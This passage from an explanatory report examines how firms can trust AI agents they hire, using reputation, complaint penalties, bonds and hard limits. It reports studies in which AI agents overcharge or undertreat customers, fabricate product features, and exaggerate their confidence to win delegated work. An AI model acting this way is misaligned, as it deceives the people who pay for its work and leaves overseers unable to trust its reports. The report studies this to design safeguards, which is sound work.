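Buyers in TruthMarketTwin learned what they had bought, but a client who can't read German may never find out whether K's work was adequate or whether a cheaper service would have been enough. Suppose K offers a basic translation and a more expensive one that includes research into legal terms. K can judge which one a contract needs, but the firm can't. K could provide only a basic translation of a difficult contract, do needless research on a simple one, or charge for research it never did. Economists call services like this *credence goods*. Other examples are car repairs and medical treatment.

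In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated such a market with GPT-5.1. Four experts competed for four consumers, each of whom had a big or a small problem with equal probability. A cheap treatment cost the expert $2 and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost $6 and solved either kind. A solved problem was worth $10 to the consumer, who could instead stay out of the market and keep $1.60.

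The simulations varied the rules, the experts' instructions and the length of the game. Experts had complete freedom, had to charge for the treatment they actually gave (*verifiability*), or had to solve the problem (*liability*). Their instructions gave no objective, or told them to maximize their own payoff, care only about fairness, or maximize both sides' combined payoff. Some markets lasted one round and others 16.

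In single-round markets without liability, consumers often refused to deal with the experts. With liability, all consumers took part, but experts not instructed to consider the consumer still overcharged. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most consumers took part even without liability, but dishonesty continued.

In half of the 16-round markets, consumers could recognize each expert from one round to the next. Erlei and Meub call this reputation, but each consumer saw only its own history and no public score. In this report's terms, the experiment tests whether a delegator's own experience of an agent keeps that agent honest.

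The table shows how often experts gave the cheap treatment for a big problem. The human figures come from a 2011 laboratory experiment by Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter, which used almost the same market.

| Experts | Free to cheat, not recognizable | Free to cheat, recognizable | Verifiable, not recognizable | Verifiable, recognizable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 73% | 64% | 53% | 36% |
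| GPT-5.1, no objective | 99.8% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 5% | 0.2% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, joint payoff | 6% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

Being recognizable made human experts more honest under both sets of rules. It made GPT-5.1 somewhat more honest when it had complete freedom and no objective, but had little or no effect when it was told to maximize its own payoff. One side effect was that, where experts were free to cheat, those told to be fair gave unnecessary expensive treatments about 22 percentage points more often when consumers could recognize them.

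The effect on consumers' income was just as mixed. When experts had complete freedom and no objective, recognition raised the consumers' combined income over 16 rounds from $103 to $184. When experts maximized their own payoff, recognition cut that income from $160 to $55, less than the $102 consumers would have made by staying out of the market.

This is partly because the AI consumers mostly chose by price and kept returning to experts who had cheated them. V then hardly depends on the expert's conduct, as in TruthMarketTwin, but here because of how the delegators themselves behave. A delegator that uses an AI agent to hire other agents should therefore give it an explicit rule for dropping those that perform badly, such as a tally of poor results with a cutoff.

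It may also have mattered that round 16 was known to be the last. In theory, an expert has no reason to be honest in the last round. Consumers expect this, so honesty in round 15 earns the expert nothing in round 16, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. It doesn't apply to a business relationship with no fixed end. However, the simulated experts cheated heavily from the start, so they were not simply waiting for the last rounds to cheat.

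The agents' instructions mattered far more than recognition did. A firm seldom sees the instructions K's operator wrote, and K's record may not reveal them if clients can't tell good work from bad. Erlei and Meub tested only one model, with 15 markets for each 16-round condition, and the setup for human experts was slightly different because they earned $1.60 if they stayed out. But the gap between about 100% and a few percent is too large for those details to explain.

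### Penalties based on complaints

Marketplaces often face the same difficulty as the firm, because they see complaints but can't tell whether they are justified. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a reputation penalty for this situation in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*. In their simulated market, AI merchants wrote product listings and often invented features to win sales. Even when the merchants were told to be honest, fabrication rates under competitive pressure were 63% to 80% across the models tested.

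The penalty, called CARP, lowers a merchant's reputation by

c × (1 + λ × reputation) × (complaint rate − τ)

whenever the complaint rate is above τ, and by nothing otherwise. Reputation runs from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. The allowance τ covers complaints that even an honest merchant receives by mistake. In the experiments it was about 7.5%. The factor λ, about 3.6, makes the penalty harsher for merchants with good reputations. Yang and colleagues reason that buyers examine a trusted merchant's claims less closely, so each complaint about it stands for more lies that nobody noticed. A merchant with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much for the same excess complaints as one with a reputation near zero.

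Honest merchants kept all their sales under CARP, compared with 96% under the beta tally that Jøsang and Ismail proposed and 91% under a flat penalty with no allowance. Buyers also benefited, because merchants with many complaints lost reputation and sold less.

The penalty alone did not make merchants more honest. Fabrication fell only when Yang and colleagues added a short note after each round in which a merchant's score had dropped. The note told the merchant to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider what might have reduced them. Once merchants could also remember that lesson, the share of added features that were invented fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for two open models, and by 17 and 34 points for two closed ones. A generic note at the same moments had almost no effect.

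Yang and colleagues conclude that merchants became honest out of self-interest, because those whose reputation never fell kept lying. But those merchants also never received the note. When a version of it appeared every round, merchants became honest even where lying carried no penalty, so the note's wording may explain much of the change. A marketplace usually can't add notes to an agent that someone else runs, but K's operator could if it wanted K to learn from complaints.

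Complaints also have to distinguish bad work from good. Suppose clients wrongly complain about 5% of good translations and rightly complain about 50% of bad ones. An agent can then do up to 5.6% of its work badly without exceeding the 7.5% allowance. If clients notice only 10% of bad translations, it can do half its work badly. K, which fails on one contract in four, would then have a complaint rate of 6.25% and incur no penalty. For work that clients can't judge, the marketplace needs to improve its checks before it refines the formula.

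### Beliefs about ability and honesty

A delegator can also ask the agent how likely it is to succeed, and an honest answer would be very useful. Suppose half of the firm's contracts suit K, and it translates 98% of those correctly but only 52% of the rest. Its overall rate is still 75%, but if K truthfully reported which contracts suited it, the firm could delegate those without a check.

The difficulty is that K's operator earns a fee only when the firm delegates. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this as a repeated game. The user can do each task herself or pay the agent a smaller amount to try it. The agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low, and reports one or the other. An honest agent always reports the truth, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most in fees. If the user does the task herself, she doesn't learn whether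 the agent would have succeeded.

The user delegates when the chance of success exceeds a threshold equivalent to the one derived earlier (0.90 for the firm's unchecked contracts).

One observation can move the user's separate beliefs about an agent's ability and honesty in opposite directions, which a single trust score would hide. For example, if K reports low confidence in a contract, the firm has more reason to think K is honest and less reason to think it is capable.

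**Conditional trust** means delegating after a high report and not after a low one. It can arise when high reports remain good enough evidence even if every strategic agent always reports high confidence. Let h be the firm's belief that K is honest. High reports then come from all the contracts that suit K and from a share 1 − h of those that don't, so the chance of success after a high report is

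[0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × (1 − h) × 0.52] / [0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − h)]

This reaches 0.90 when h is about 0.79. If the firm is less confident than that in K's honesty, it shouldn't delegate unchecked contracts, no matter what K reports.

**Blind trust** means delegating whether the agent reports high or low confidence. It can arise when the user thinks the agent is very able but has real doubts about its honesty. Suppose 95% of contracts suit K, the firm sees only a 20% chance that K is honest, and strategic agents report low confidence on everything. Most low reports would concern contracts that suit K, so the chance of success after a low report would still be about 95%. The firm would delegate anyway, and a strategic agent would lose nothing by reporting low. If the firm were sure K was honest, a low report would mean a 52% chance of success, and the firm would keep the contract.

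Arghal and colleagues prove that, in the two-round game they analyze, strategic agents never settle on reporting honestly. If users believed every report, they would blame bad luck for any failure that followed a high report, so the agent could exaggerate without penalty.

A better reputation gives a strategic agent more room to exaggerate, because clients forgive it more readily. If its reputation is good enough to survive a failure, the agent always claims high confidence. If one failure would end the client's trust, the agent always exaggerates when today's fee is worth more to it than the chance of failure multiplied by the value of the later fee, which is again a comparison of g with dV. K's difficult contracts have a 48% chance of failure, so the later fee has to be worth more than about twice today's fee before K's operator holds back at all, and even then the operator exaggerates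 some of the time.

An agent may also understate its confidence to avoid a test it expects to fail. In the model, this happens only if the user thinks fewer than half of agents are honest.

Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's place and told it the true chance of success for each task. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and on 98% of those it would probably complete. In many cases it exaggerated less than the theory predicts, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate and how well its reputation would survive a failure.

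The model also answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and estimated its chances of getting them right. Asked directly, it reported an average confidence of 82% and got 73% right. When its reported confidence decided whether it got the work, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 to 19 percentage points. Among answers with a reported confidence of at least 90%, accuracy fell from 87% to 74%.

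A user who believed the reports would lose 68% of the benefit an honest agent could have provided. A user who knew how the model reports would recover less than a third of that loss, because exaggerated reports no longer separate the tasks it can do from those it can't. These estimates come from applying the model's behavior to a simulated user who calculates perfectly, so they show how serious the problem could be rather than what people lose in practice.

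The firm can reduce K's incentive to exaggerate by asking for its confidence after assigning the job, and using the answer to decide how closely to check the work. K's operator may still exaggerate if a closer check could cost it money. The firm should also give K some of the contracts on which K reports low confidence, and check that work fully, because otherwise the firm will never learn whether those reports are accurate.

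### What reputation is worth to a repeat seller

Reputation can still discipline an agent if a good name brings in enough extra income, and there is experimental evidence that it does for human sellers. For *The value of reputation on eBay* (2006), Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues worked with an established dealer in vintage postcards. He sold one lot from each matched pair under his usual name and the other under a new name, with the assignment made at random. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more for the lots sold under his usual name.

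The random assignment matters because successful sellers often also have better photographs and descriptions, and researchers studying ordinary sales can mistake the effect of those for an effect of reputation. The 15 or so earlier studies that Resnick and colleagues review differ on how much positive or negative ratings change prices.

The comparison with a new name also applies to an operator that might cheat and start again. Suppose K's operator charges $200 per contract and would need 50 contracts to rebuild its reputation. At 8.1%, starting again would cost it $16.20 per contract, or $810 in total. That would deter it from selling a client's secrets for $600 if discovery were certain, but not if the chance of discovery were one half, because the expected loss would then be only $405. The percentage comes from postcards, so it is only a rough guide to what clients would pay for a translator's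 reputation.

The same dealer ran all the accounts, so the experiment measured the reward for a good reputation but did not test whether that reward makes sellers behave better. In a smaller experiment, one or two negative ratings did not change what buyers would pay a new seller. A new seller might therefore get away with an early lapse, at least until its ratings became noticeably worse.

### Bonds, proofs and hard limits

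Reputation is one of several ways to make an agent safe to use. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026), a proposed trust protocol for agents, cites Hu and Rong's list of six bases for trust between agents: brief, claim, proof, stake, reputation and constraint. Proofs, stakes and constraints are the main candidates for replacing reputation where it is weak, because they can work even when an agent has no future work to lose.

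A stake, or bond, adds to what the operator loses if someone proves a breach. With a bond of S, breaking the limits pays only when g is greater than d(V + S). For the merger agreement, with g at $5,000, V at $1,000 and a 50% chance of discovery, the bond has to be at least $9,000. If the chance of discovery is only 5%, it has to be $99,000, which few operators could afford. Bonds are therefore much better suited to breaches that a client is likely to detect and can prove.

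Bonds can also reveal an agent's ability. Suppose an operator forfeits $900 for each serious error that the firm's lawyer finds, and the lawyer finds 80% of them. The operator loses an average of $180 per contract if its agent makes a serious error in a quarter of contracts, but only about $22 if the agent makes one in 3% of them. The operator of the weaker agent has to charge more or withdraw, even if the operator is honest. But the bond also gives the client a reason to claim errors that don't exist, so someone independent has to decide whether a claimed error is real.

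Proofs remove the need to trust the agent on whatever they cover but, as explained earlier, they suit calculations much better than translations.

A hard limit makes a breach impossible rather than just deterring it. If the firm runs K in an environment with no internet access and deletes the text afterwards, K can't paste the contract into an outside website, whatever its motives. The limit also stops K from looking up unfamiliar terms online, and it does nothing to prevent a careless or deliberate mistranslation.

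| Work | Main safeguard | Why it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly product brochures | Reputation | Cheating on one job gains little, and clients soon notice poor work |
| Contracts whose errors a lawyer can establish | A bond, with the lawyer's check | Someone can prove a failure, and the bond can exceed the gain |
| Calculations on private data | Proof | A client can verify the result without seeing the data |
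| Confidential or irreversible work | Hard limits | A breach may leave no trace, or come to light too late |
| A one-off or final job | A bond, or payment held back | The agent has no future work to lose |

Most delegators will need more than one of these. TruthMarketTwin got its better results by adding warrants to ratings, which supports using bonds alongside reputation but does not show that bonds could replace it. Reputation also covers qualities that are hard to write into a bond or a proof, such as whether K asks a sensible question when a clause is ambiguous.

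The firm should also change its safeguards when its relationship with K changes. If K's operator announces that it will close in a month, K's record hasn't changed, but the operator has much less to lose. The firm can still send K brochures and pay once it approves the work, but it should withdraw K's access to confidential files at once. For any remaining contracts, it should hold back part of the fee until its lawyer has read them.
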